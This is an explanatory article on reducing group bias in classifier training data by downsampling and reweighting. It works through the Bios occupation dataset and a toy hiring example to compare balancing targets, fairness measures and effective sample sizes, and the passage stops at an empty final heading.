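# Downsampling and reweighting to reduce group bias in training data: how each works and when each fails

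## What are group imbalance and pre-processing?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a biography to an occupation or a loan application to "approve" or "refuse". It learns from training data, which consists of examples whose correct class is already known. Group imbalance means that demographic groups, such as women and men, appear unevenly in those examples. It does most harm when one group dominates a particular class, because the classifier then tends to make more mistakes on members of that class who belong to the other group. Pre-processing methods try to remedy this by changing the training data before learning starts. Two of the simplest are downsampling, which deletes examples of the overrepresented combinations of group and class, and reweighting, which keeps every example but makes the rare combinations count more.

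### The Bios data

Much of the research on this problem in text uses one dataset, usually called Bios. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave them 397,340 biographies in English. They removed the first sentence of each one, since it names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from pronouns, because people usually write such biographies in the third person. The gender labels are therefore binary, and the team acknowledged that this simplification leaves some people out.

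About 257,000 of the biographies are training examples. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists their counts by profession and gender. They include 11,189 female and 1,127 male nurses, and 1,308 female and 7,521 male surgeons. Training examples that share a class and a group form a cell, so Bios has 56 cells, one for each combination of profession and gender. The largest cell holds 42,130 male professors, and the smallest holds 88 female rappers.

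### How gender becomes a shortcut

Suppose a classifier had to separate nurses from surgeons using only gender. Labeling every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon would be correct for 18,710 of the 21,145 people, or 88.5%. Labeling everyone a nurse would be correct for 58.2%. Training adjusts a classifier to lower its average error, and few single words in a biography can lower it as much as gender does.

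Real classifiers also use the rest of the text, but gender still shifts their predictions. For example, a phrase might be three times as common in surgeons' biographies as in nurses', for men and women alike. Among the men, surgeons outnumber nurses by 6.7 to 1, so the phrase raises the odds of "surgeon" to 20 to 1, and the classifier predicts "surgeon". Among the women, nurses outnumber surgeons by 8.6 to 1, so the same phrase only lowers the odds of "nurse" to 2.9 to 1, and the classifier still predicts "nurse". This use of gender is statistically sound on average, but it misclassifies a female surgeon when a man with the same biography would have been classified correctly.

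De-Arteaga and colleagues tested for this. They trained three classifiers, ranging from simple word counts to a neural network, then removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he". The predicted occupation changed for 4.6% to 12.2% of people, depending on the classifier. With the original wording, the word-count classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have started from a list with a smaller share of women than the profession itself. Across occupations, the fewer women in a job, the worse the classifiers did on women relative to men, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86.

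### Three kinds of imbalance

Bios is imbalanced in three ways. Its classes differ in size, with 76,748 professors and 911 rappers. Its groups differ slightly in size, with women making up 46% of the people. Group is also associated with class, which Han and colleagues call "stereotyping". For example, women are 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons. The first three rows below are invented samples of 100 people, each with only one kind of imbalance. The last row shows the real counts.

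| Imbalance | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female surgeons | Male surgeons | Nurses among women | Nurses among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between classes | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| Between groups | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Association of group with class | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| Bios | 11,189 | 1,127 | 1,308 | 7,521 | 89.5% | 13.0% |

Only the association makes gender useful for predicting occupation. In the first two rows, knowing that someone is a woman does not change the probability that she is a nurse.

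Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, express the same point as a formula. They split the input x into core features c, which truly indicate the class y, and an attribute, here the group g. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(g | y, c) / P(g | c)] × P(y).

The last factor represents class imbalance, and the middle one the association between group and class. The middle factor equals one if group and class are independent given the core features. In the nurse and surgeon example, the odds that a woman is a nurse rather than a surgeon are 8.6 to 1. A factor of 1.4 comes from nurses being more numerous, and a factor of 6.1 comes from the association with gender.

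Yang and colleagues also list plain attribute imbalance among the things that lower a classifier's confidence on rare groups. By their formula, however, a group's rarity should cancel out if it is equally rare in every class. The harm in that case seems to arise because the classifier has too few examples to learn how the rare group writes or looks.

An experiment by Han and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the association between class and group. They classified tweets as happy or sad and grouped them by whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. Classes and groups were each split evenly, but the four combinations held 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the data, as in the third row of the table. An ordinary classifier trained on these tweets recognised the two groups' moods at rates that differed by about 39 points. The team then removed the association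 and varied the share of happy tweets from 20% to 80%. The gap stayed between roughly 10 and 18 points for every model, including the ordinary one. The association therefore accounts for most of the gap here, though a balanced dataset still leaves some.

### Measuring the harm

Researchers use several measures of unfairness, and a classifier can pass one while failing another. For example, a lender might have 100 male applicants, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 female applicants, of whom 30 would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. Classifiers A, B and C differ only in their decisions about the women.

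| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay: approved | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Men who would default: approved | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Women who would repay: approved | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Women who would default: approved | 14 of 70 | 14 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| Approval rate, men and women | 56%, 32% | 56%, 38% | 56%, 56% |
| True positive rate, men and women | 80%, 60% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
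| False positive rate, men and women | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 46% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% | 54% |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups, regardless of the applicants' true class. Only C achieves it. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) defines "discrimination" as the difference between these rates. In its toy example, four of five men and two of five women get a job, a difference of 40 percentage points.

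*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects to demographic parity on two grounds. Parity lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as C does when it approves 32 women who will default. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ, because approving exactly the 60 men and 30 women who would repay violates it. The paper proposes two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. B and C both satisfy this. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and only B meets both requirements.

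The choice of fairness measure matters a lot on the Bios data. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open language models to pick an occupation for each biography, without training them on the task. They measured unfairness as the distance between the occupations predicted for men and those predicted for women, which is related to demographic parity. The model with the smallest distance, 13.3 points, was right on only 28.7% of the biographies. The most accurate model, right on 74.6%, had a distance of 23.5. Because men and women in Bios hold different jobs, a perfect classifier would have a distance of about 23, based on the training counts.

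For this reason, most work on Bios uses the true positive rate gap, the difference between groups in the share of a class's true members that the model classifies correctly. In the loan example, the gap is 20 points for A and zero for B and C. Bios has 28 occupations, and each serves in turn as the positive class. The word-count classifier's gap for surgeons was 16.5 points. Han and colleagues square the 28 gaps, average them, and take the square root. This root-mean-square gap gives extra weight to large disparities. For example, gaps of 0, 0 and 30 points average 10 but have a root mean square of 17.3. Squaring also stops a gap in favour of men in one occupation from cancelling a gap in favour of women in another. The problem persists in models newer than the 2019 classifiers. For Llama-3.1, an open language model from Meta, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall gap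 of about 6 points and a root-mean-square gap of 28.5 on a reduced version of Bios.

A gap can also close because the classifier gets worse at recognising male surgeons. If it missed them as often as it missed women, the gap would be zero, but no woman would be better off. Worst-group accuracy guards against this by reporting accuracy in the group where the model does worst, where each group is a cell, or combination of class and attribute. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a neural network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. It was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% of the time in its worst cell. The smallest cell, blond men, held 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure precision, which is the share of cases given a label that truly belong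 to it. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and found that worst-group accuracy trades off against worst-case precision.

### Where pre-processing fits

An engineer can try to reduce any of these gaps at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training algorithm, for example by adding a penalty when the two groups' errors differ. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's outputs. Hardt and colleagues use post-processing. Their method takes an existing credit score and sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates match.

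Pre-processing is common, but researchers study in-processing more often. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers for tabular data. Of these, 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one.

Pre-processing is appealing largely for practical reasons. Its output is just another dataset, so almost any learning algorithm can use it. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *BiMi Sheets* that such methods generally suit any task that the type of data allows, and that practitioners want tools that fit into their existing systems. Pre-processing also needs group labels only during training, whereas separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision. Kamiran and Calders rule out using group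 labels at that stage for their own methods, partly because the lender may be legally accountable for the decision and partly because it seems contradictory to use gender to ensure that decisions do not depend on gender.

Pre-processing offers a weaker guarantee than post-processing because it changes the data an algorithm will learn from rather than the algorithm's decisions. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data is likely to discriminate less.

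### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting the gender column is the most obvious form of pre-processing, but it may not reduce bias because other columns, such as occupation or marital status, carry much of the same information. When Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from US census data, it discriminated by 16.48 points with the sex attribute and 16.65 points without it.

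Deletion does sometimes help. On Dutch census data, the same change cut discrimination from 34.91 points to 17.92, which is still a large gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, and the gaps between men and women shrank with almost no loss of accuracy. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and they still correlated with the share of women in the job. A second classifier, trained to guess gender from the stripped text, was 65.5% to 68.2% accurate on a test set where chance would give 50%, helped by words such as "husband" and "women". Too many words correlate with gender for deleting them all to be feasible. Downsampling and reweighting leave the words and columns alone. Downsampling changes how many examples of each cell the classifier learns from, and reweighting changes how much each example counts.

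## How do downsampling and reweighting work?

Both methods start by counting the examples in each cell. Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past job applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 | 320 | 800 | 60% |
| Group B | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 | 54% |

Group B makes up 30% of the rejected applicants but only 11% of the accepted ones, so group membership helps a classifier predict the outcome. In the formulas below, n(y,g) is the number of examples in the cell for class y and group g, n(y) and n(g) are the totals for class y and group g, and N is the size of the dataset. |Y| and |G| are the numbers of classes and groups, which are both two here.

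### Downsampling

In the definition that Han and colleagues use, downsampling equalises the groups within each class and preserves the original ratio between the classes. It takes five steps:

1. In each class, find the count of the smallest group, m(y). With equal groups, the class can supply at most |G| × m(y) examples.
2. Divide that number by n(y). This is the largest share of the class that can survive.
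3. Take the lowest of these shares over all the classes, and call it r.
4. From every cell of class y, draw r × n(y) / |G| examples at random without replacement, and delete the rest.
5. Train the classifier on the remaining data in the ordinary way.

The accepted class has 60 members of group B, so the employer can keep at most 120 of its 540 people, or 22.2%, with equal numbers from each group. In the rejected class, the employer can keep up to 280 of 460, or 60.9%. Applying the lower share to both classes keeps the acceptance rate at 54%. This leaves 60 accepted and 51 rejected applicants from each group, 222 people in all.

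Preserving the class ratio discards so much data because the class with the largest imbalance between groups determines the sampling rate for every class. The employer could have kept all 140 rejected members of group B and matched them with 140 from group A. Instead, it deletes 89 of the 140 from group B, even though group B is the scarce group, because the data contain so few accepted members of group B.

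The effect is larger with 28 classes. The occupation with the most uneven gender split in Bios is dietitian, with 183 men among 2,567 people. Keeping equal numbers of men and women leaves 366 dietitians, or 14.3% of the class, so every other occupation must also shrink to 14.3% of its size. About 5,500 of the 34,618 female professors remain, although professors are split almost evenly between women and men. About 36,700 of the 257,478 training examples remain, which agrees with the 37,000 that *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) reports for this procedure. Without dietitians, who make up 1% of the data, nurses would set the rate at 18.3%, and about 46,700 examples would remain.

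An engineer can avoid most of this loss by letting the ratio between classes change. Within each class, every group is then cut only to the size of the smallest group in that class. The employer keeps 60 accepted and 140 rejected applicants from each group, 400 people in total, and Bios keeps about 192,000 biographies. But only 30% of the employer's remaining records show an acceptance, down from 54%, so a classifier trained on them would reject too readily. Counting each remaining acceptance 1.8 times and each rejection 0.66 times restores the ratio to 54 to 46 without removing any of the 400 people.

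An earlier version of the method let the frequency of each label drift. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) deleted photographs until the ratio of men to women for every label lay between 1/α and α, with no condition on how common each label remained. It tested α values of 3, 2 and 1, where 1 means equal numbers. On imSitu, where each photograph has one activity label, the strictest limit cut the training set from 24,301 images to 14,684. On COCO, where photographs show several labelled objects, it cut the set from 22,826 to 6,156. Deleting a COCO photograph to balance one object can unbalance another, so the team had to repeat the process until every object met the limit. Tightening the limit from 2 to 1 removed more than half of the COCO images of women, who were already the minority.

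### Reweighting

Reweighting deletes nobody. A classifier learns by adjusting itself to lower its loss, a number that grows as its prediction for an example gets worse. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples, and reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight before taking the average. In the form that Han and colleagues use, the weight is inversely proportional to the size of the example's cell:

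w(y,g) = N / (|Y| × |G| × n(y,g)).

For the 1,000 applicants, this gives weights of 0.52 for accepted and 0.78 for rejected members of group A, and 4.17 for accepted and 1.79 for rejected members of group B. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If it gives an accepted applicant a 60% chance of acceptance, the loss is 0.51. Weighting changes this to 0.27 in group A and 2.13 in group B. The same error now counts eight times as much in group B as in group A, because group A has eight times as many accepted applicants.

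The weights in each cell add up to 250, a quarter of the total. Han, Baldwin and Cohn leave out the factor |Y| × |G|, so their weights are four times as large here. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change which model has the lowest average loss, but it can matter in practice if the size of each training step, or a penalty on model complexity, stays fixed while the losses grow.

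Learning algorithms that don't minimise a loss can often use weights too. Kamiran and Calders point out that any method that works by counting can apply them directly. A decision tree, for example, can count a person with a weight of 1.8 as 1.8 people.

### The target and the means

Besides differing in whether they delete data, the two procedures produce different kinds of balance. Downsampling in this form produces conditional balance, which means that groups are equal within each class and class ratios are unchanged. After downsampling, 54% of the employer's data are acceptances. Reweighting with inverse cell frequencies produces joint balance, in which every cell has the same share, so the classes are also equal. After reweighting, acceptances carry 50% of the weight.

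Neither target belongs to its method. The average loss is a sum over cells,

L = Σ p(y,g) × L(y,g),

where p(y,g) = n(y,g)/N is the cell's share of the data and L(y,g) is the average loss within it. To train as if the cells had some other shares q(y,g), an engineer only needs the weights

w(y,g) = q(y,g) / p(y,g).

Downsampling can produce the same shares as reweighting by deleting examples. The cell with the largest weight, w_max, keeps all its examples, and every other cell, with weight w, keeps a fraction w/w_max of its own. This leaves N / w_max examples. Balancing the cells jointly this way leaves 1,000/4.17, or 240 people, 60 from each cell.

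For conditional balance the weight is

w(y,g) = n(y) / (|G| × n(y,g)).

This gives weights of 0.56 for accepted and 0.72 for rejected members of group A, and 4.50 for accepted and 1.64 for rejected members of group B. Dividing 1,000 by the largest weight, 4.50, gives the 222 people found above.

The choice of target makes a much bigger difference on Bios. Under conditional balance, the largest weight is 7.0, for male dietitians. Under joint balance, it is 52, for the 88 female rappers, while each of the 42,130 male professors gets a weight of 0.11. Most of the female rappers' extra weight comes from making rappers as common as every other occupation, which multiplies the 5.2 they would get under conditional balance by ten. Joint balance by deletion would leave 88 biographies in each of 56 cells, or 4,928 in total.

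Comparing "downsampling" with "reweighting" on Bios can therefore mean comparing two targets as well as two methods. The usual pairing of downsampling with conditional balance and reweighting with joint balance seems to come from *Balancing out Bias*. Han, Baldwin and Cohn tested both deletion and weighting with each of three targets, but a later table in the paper has only one row for each method, and its Bios figures match that pairing. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, which shares three authors with that paper, cites it for both methods and defines them the same way.

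The third target in those tests was to equalise the groups across the whole dataset, regardless of class. The employer would give everyone in group A a weight of 0.625 and everyone in group B a weight of 2.5. The groups would then count equally, but their acceptance rates would still be 60% and 30%, so group membership would be as useful for predicting acceptance as before.

### Kamiran–Calders weights

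The oldest of these weighting schemes in fairness research has another target. Kamiran and Calders, who call their method "reweighing", ask how large each cell would be if group and class were independent, and divide that by its actual size:

w(y,g) = P(y) × P(g) / P(y,g) = n(y) × n(g) / (N × n(y,g)).

Of the 1,000 applicants, 54% were accepted and 20% belong to group B. If acceptance were independent of group, 10.8% of applicants, or 108 people, would be accepted members of group B. There are actually 60, so each gets a weight of 108/60, or 1.80. Rejected members of group B get a weight of 0.66, and accepted and rejected members of group A get 0.90 and 1.15. The weighted acceptance rate is now 54% in both groups. The method preserves the overall share of each group and each class, so group B still has 20% of the total weight. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not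 Harmless*, describe the method as implicitly enforcing demographic parity, because it gives both groups the same rate of positive labels.

*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) proposes another target, which equalises the classes within each group but keeps the groups at their original sizes. It gives each example the weight n(g)/n(y,g). Dividing these weights by |Y| makes them average one. For the employer, the divided weights are 0.83 for accepted and 1.25 for rejected members of group A, and 1.67 and 0.71 for those of group B.

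The four targets come from two decisions: whether to equalise the classes or keep their ratio, and whether to equalise the groups or keep their sizes. The first table shows each cell's share of the total. The second shows the weights, and the number of people left if the employer deletes records instead of reweighting them.

| Target | A accepted | A rejected | B accepted | B rejected | Classes | Groups |
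|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 48% | 32% | 6% | 14% | – | – |
| Conditional balance | 27% | 23% | 27% | 23% | kept | equalised |
| Joint balance | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | equalised | equalised |
| Kamiran–Calders | 43.2% | 36.8% | 10.8% | 9.2% | kept | kept |
| FairBalance | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | equalised | kept |

| Target | A accepted | A rejected | B accepted | B rejected | People left after deletion |
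|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional balance | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.50 | 1.64 | 222 |
| Joint balance | 0.52 | 0.78 | 4.17 | 1.79 | 240 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.66 | 555 |
| FairBalance | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.71 | 600 |

Keeping the groups at their original sizes makes the largest weights much smaller here. Group B is a fifth of the applicants, and raising it to half is the main reason those weights are so large. How much information the weighted data retain depends on all the weights, not only the largest.

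### When the targets coincide

The Kamiran–Calders weight equals the conditional balance weight multiplied by |G| × P(g). With two groups of equal size, this factor is one and the two sets of weights are identical. In Kamiran and Calders' example of five men and five women, both formulas give weights of 1.5 for the two women who got a job, 0.67 for the three women who did not, 0.75 for the four men who got a job and 2 for the man who did not. In Bios, where women make up 46% of the people, the two sets of weights differ by about 8%.

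When groups differ in size, Kamiran–Calders weights and conditional-balance weights can differ in direction as well as size. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of ten candidates for promotion in a fire department, seven white and three Hispanic. Five white candidates and one Hispanic candidate were promoted. The Kamiran–Calders weights are 0.84 for promoted white candidates, 1.8 for promoted Hispanic candidates, 1.4 for unpromoted white candidates and 0.6 for unpromoted Hispanic candidates. Conditional balance would give every unpromoted candidate a weight of 1, because two are white and two are Hispanic. The Kamiran–Calders method gives the unpromoted white candidates more weight because it makes each class match the sample, which is 70% white.

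Conditional and joint balance are the same when the classes are equal in size. Han and colleagues classified tweets as happy or sad, and their dataset has equal numbers of each, so results on it cannot show which target is better.

### Why independence matters

All four targets make the ratio of accepted to rejected applicants the same in both groups. Yu and colleagues show why this is necessary for equalised odds, using logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Let f be the predicted probability of acceptance. If the model has a constant term and group membership among its inputs, then at the minimum of the weighted loss its errors cancel within each group:

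w(1,g) × Σ(1 − f) = w(0,g) × Σ f.

The left-hand sum runs over the group's accepted applicants and the right-hand sum over its rejected ones. Suppose the model is fair in the sense that accepted applicants have the same average score c₁ in both groups, and rejected applicants the same average score c₀. Substituting these averages gives

[w(1,g) × n(1,g)] / [w(0,g) × n(0,g)] = c₀ / (1 − c₁).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the weighted class ratio on the left must be too. In the employer's original data, the ratio is 1.5 for group A and 0.43 for group B, so an unweighted model of this kind cannot give both groups the same average scores within each class.

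Equal ratios do not guarantee fairness, however. Yu and colleagues prove that when the ratios are exactly one, as in joint balance and FairBalance, c₀ and c₁ must add up to one in each group. The average odds difference, computed from scores, is then zero on the training data. This measure averages the groups' differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, which can cancel. For example, if accepted and rejected applicants score 0.8 and 0.2 in group A, and 0.7 and 0.3 in group B, the average odds difference is zero even though the model is worse at telling group B's applicants apart.

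Han, Baldwin and Cohn derive conditional balance differently. They use the average logarithmic loss on a cell as a stand-in for its true positive rate, because the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the members' true class. Giving the groups equal weight within a class should then narrow the true positive rate gap. The stand-in is imperfect because a true positive rate depends only on which class the model picks. For a task with one favourable class, they would reweight only that class. The employer would use weights of 0.56 and 4.50 for accepted applicants and leave every rejected applicant at 1. In Bios, they treat each occupation in turn as the favourable class, so the rule becomes full conditional balance.

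### Sampling with replacement

A third way to reach a target distribution is to draw examples at random with replacement, so that small cells grow through duplication and large ones shrink. Han and colleagues use this to build datasets with any chosen distribution. For a dataset of m examples, they draw m × q(y,g) from each cell.

Kamiran and Calders proposed sampling for learning algorithms that cannot use weights. In their example, 40 people fall into cells of 8, 12, 12 and 8, and sampling brings each cell to 10. On the employer's data, their uniform sampling would draw 432 accepted and 368 rejected members of group A, and 108 accepted and 92 rejected members of group B. The dataset would still have 1,000 rows, but each cell would grow or shrink by 48.

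Their preferential sampling reaches the same cell sizes but chooses people by score. It first trains a model to rank everyone by their probability of acceptance, and then works on the borderline cases:

- It removes the 48 accepted members of group A with the lowest scores, and the 48 rejected members of group B with the highest.
- It duplicates the 48 accepted members of group B with the lowest scores, and the 48 rejected members of group A with the highest.

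The reasoning is that discrimination most likely affected the people near the boundary. Unlike uniform sampling, targeting them also changes what a typical member of each cell looks like, so no single weight per cell could reproduce the effect.

Neural networks learn from small batches of examples, so sampling can happen during training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, adjust each example's chance of entering a batch so that each cell contributes the same number of examples on average. For the employer, a batch of 32 would then contain an average of eight accepted members of group B. With weights, it would contain an average of about two, each counting 4.17 times. The average effect is the same, but about 14% of the weighted batches would contain no accepted members of group B.

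The deleted examples can also change during training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a version that draws a fresh subsample in every epoch, or pass through the data. If the employer kept 60 people per cell in each epoch, each accepted member of group A would have a one-in-eight chance of selection per epoch, and 93% of them would appear at least once in 20 epochs. A single deletion before training would permanently remove seven-eighths of them. The paper also describes loss weights with an upper limit, which stops a few examples from dominating but leaves the data short of the target. If the employer capped the conditional balance weights at 2, group B would have 31% of the accepted class's weight instead of half.

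*Misaligned by Design* (2025) lists three drawbacks of sampling with replacement: it loses the examples that aren't drawn, includes redundant copies of others and adds randomness. Fair-SMOTE, one of the methods that Yu and colleagues test, avoids exact repeats by generating synthetic examples until all the cells are equal. Bringing each of the employer's cells up to 480 would require 920 synthetic applicants, nearly half of the new dataset.

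### Partial balancing

An engineer can also stop partway. Han and colleagues mix the original distribution with the target,

p′(y,g) = (1 − α) × p(y,g) + α × q(y,g),

where α = 0 leaves the data unchanged and α = 1 reaches the target. The corresponding weight is 1 − α + α × w(y,g). Halfway to conditional balance, the employer's largest weight falls from 4.50 to 2.75, and deletion keeps 364 people instead of 222. Values above 1 overshoot: women are about 90% of the nurses in Bios, 50% at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2.

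### Names in papers and software

Papers use the names of these methods inconsistently. "Reweighing", without the t, usually means the Kamiran–Calders method. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, uses that spelling and computes the same four weights, then multiplies them by any existing weights in the data, such as survey weights. *FairReweighing* (2025) keeps the spelling and extends the method to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. But Ionescu et al. and Saini et al. call the Kamiran–Calders method "reweighting", the word that Han et al. use for inverse cell frequencies. Idrissi et al. use "reweighting" for changing the sampling probabilities without changing the loss of each example.

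"Resampling" is just as ambiguous. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for making models robust to changes in where their data come from, it means deleting examples, whereas Kamiran and Calders' sampling both deletes and duplicates them. *FairLib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that avoids some of this confusion by requiring users who choose resampling to specify, in a separate setting, which distribution the resampled data should have.

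## How much information does each method lose?

Deleting records to balance the employer's four cells jointly leaves 240 of the 1,000 records. Reweighting keeps all 1,000, but they hold less information than 1,000 evenly weighted records would, because a few with large weights dominate the average. Both methods can be compared by effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same variance as the weighted data.

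### Deriving the effective sample size

Take a single model and hold it fixed. The aim is to estimate its balanced loss, which is its average loss in a population where cell k has the target share q_k. The data contain n_k examples from that cell. If individual losses have variance σ², the average over n_k independent examples has variance σ²/n_k. Weighting multiplies each cell's average by q_k, which multiplies its variance by q_k², and then adds up the cells:

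Variance = σ² × Σ(q_k² / n_k).

A plain average of n examples has variance σ²/n, so the effective sample size is

n_eff = 1 / Σ(q_k² / n_k) = (Σw)² / Σw².

The second form uses the weights of individual examples. *FOSSIL* (2025) links it to survey sampling, where unequal weights increase the variance of an estimate in the same way.

Under joint balance, each of the K cells has a share of 1/K, so weighting has an effective sample size of K²/Σ(1/n_k). Deletion leaves K × n_min examples, where n_min is the size of the smallest cell. Dividing the first by the second gives weighting's advantage:

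K / Σ(n_min / n_k).

The smallest cell adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, and every other cell adds between 0 and 1. The advantage therefore lies between 1 and K. It is 1 when all cells are the same size and approaches K when one cell is far smaller than all the others.

For the employer, the four values of 1/n_k add up to 0.02902, so weighting gives an effective sample size of 16/0.02902, or about 551 people. The same calculation works for the other targets.

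| Target | People left after deletion | Effective size with weighting | Advantage of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional balance | 222 | 524 | 2.4 |
| Joint balance | 240 | 551 | 2.3 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 555 | 937 | 1.7 |
| FairBalance | 600 | 933 | 1.6 |

Suppose the fixed model is wrong about 20% of the people in every cell. Under joint balance, the standard error of its estimated error rate would be 2.6 percentage points with deletion and 1.7 with weighting.

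Under joint balance, the scarcest cell, the 60 accepted members of group B, contributes 57% of the variance. Adding another 60 of them would raise the effective sample size from 551 to 774, while adding another 60 accepted members of group A would raise it only to 556. Even unlimited data on group A could not raise it above 672. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) proves a similar limit for an estimator of how risks vary between groups. When the minority's share is small, the estimator's effective sample size is the number of people in the minority.

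The derivation assumes that losses vary equally in every cell, which is often false. A classifier might be reliably right about group A and erratic about group B. If losses in group B had four times the variance of those in group A, weighting's advantage under joint balance would fall from 2.3 to 1.7. It could not fall below 1, because weighting averages over all of a cell's examples, including those that deletion would discard. The assumption that the model is fixed in advance matters much more, because the data is used to choose the model.

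### The Bios counts

Han and colleagues publish counts for Bios, a real dataset with 56 cells, so we can do the same arithmetic there. The third row of the table shows the compromise, in which the engineer cuts the larger gender group in each occupation to the size of the smaller one, then uses weights to restore the class ratios.

| Target and method | Biographies kept | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
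| Joint balance, deletion | 4,928 | 4,900 |
| Joint balance, weighting | 257,478 | 41,500 |
| Conditional balance, deletion within classes and class weights | 192,158 | 151,500 |
| Conditional balance, deletion | 36,711 | 36,700 |
| Conditional balance, weighting | 257,478 | 204,000 |

Under joint balance, weighting gives an effective sample size 8.4 times as large as deletion does, but still loses five-sixths of the original sample size. The 88 female rappers and 136 female DJs together make up fewer than one in a thousand of the biographies but contribute a quarter of the variance.

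Under conditional balance, weighting reduces the effective sample size by only a fifth, because large occupations such as professor and physician are already split almost evenly by gender. Deletion reduces it by six-sevenths, mostly because preserving the class ratios requires every occupation to shrink by the same proportion as dietitians. If the engineer preserves those ratios with weights instead, the effective size rises from 36,700 to 151,500, even though 65,000 biographies are still deleted.

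These figures don't show which target is better, because they describe the precision of different averages. The 41,500 is for joint balance, which gives rappers as much weight as professors, and the 204,000 is for conditional balance.

### Bounds for importance weighting

Importance weighting is the general name for correcting a mismatch between training data and a target population by weighting examples. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, studied how far a weighted training loss can stray from the true loss. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

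R ≤ R_w + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2 d₂ ln(1/δ) / m).

Here R is the true loss in the target population, R_w is the weighted training loss and m is the number of training examples. M is the largest weight, and d₂ is the average squared weight.

With one weight per cell, m/M in this bound is the number of examples that deletion would leave, and m/d₂ is the effective sample size, both of which were calculated earlier. For the employer under joint balance, the true loss exceeds the weighted training loss by at most 11.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. After deletion, the margin is 16.6 points. These margins are only illustrative, because the theorem assumes that the weights are known in advance, whereas the employer calculates them from the same 1,000 records.

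The bound also extends to a model chosen from a finite list, which partly relaxes the assumption of a fixed model. The term ln(1/δ) then grows by the logarithm of the list's length, because a longer list gives more chances for some model to have a low training loss by luck. If the employer chose among 1,000 models, the margins would widen to 21.7 points with weighting and 31.5 after deletion. But the bound only limits how far off the training loss can be, so a tighter bound for weighting does not prove that the model chosen with weighting makes fewer errors.

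Importance weighting can also fail badly. In one experiment, Cortes and colleagues drew training data with 0.3 times the spread of the target population. The weighted classifier's error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples, though learning succeeded when the ratio was 0.75. When the training distribution is too narrow, a few extreme points receive enormous weights and largely determine which classifier is selected. Cell weights stay finite as long as every cell has at least one example, but a cell with only a few examples causes much the same problem.

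Capping the largest weights is a common response. In the easier version of that experiment, a cap made no difference until it affected the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Replacing each weight with the average of similar weights gave better results than the standard weights. According to the accompanying theory, making weights more even reduces variance but introduces bias when the weights depart from the target.

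### Choosing weights for a finite sample

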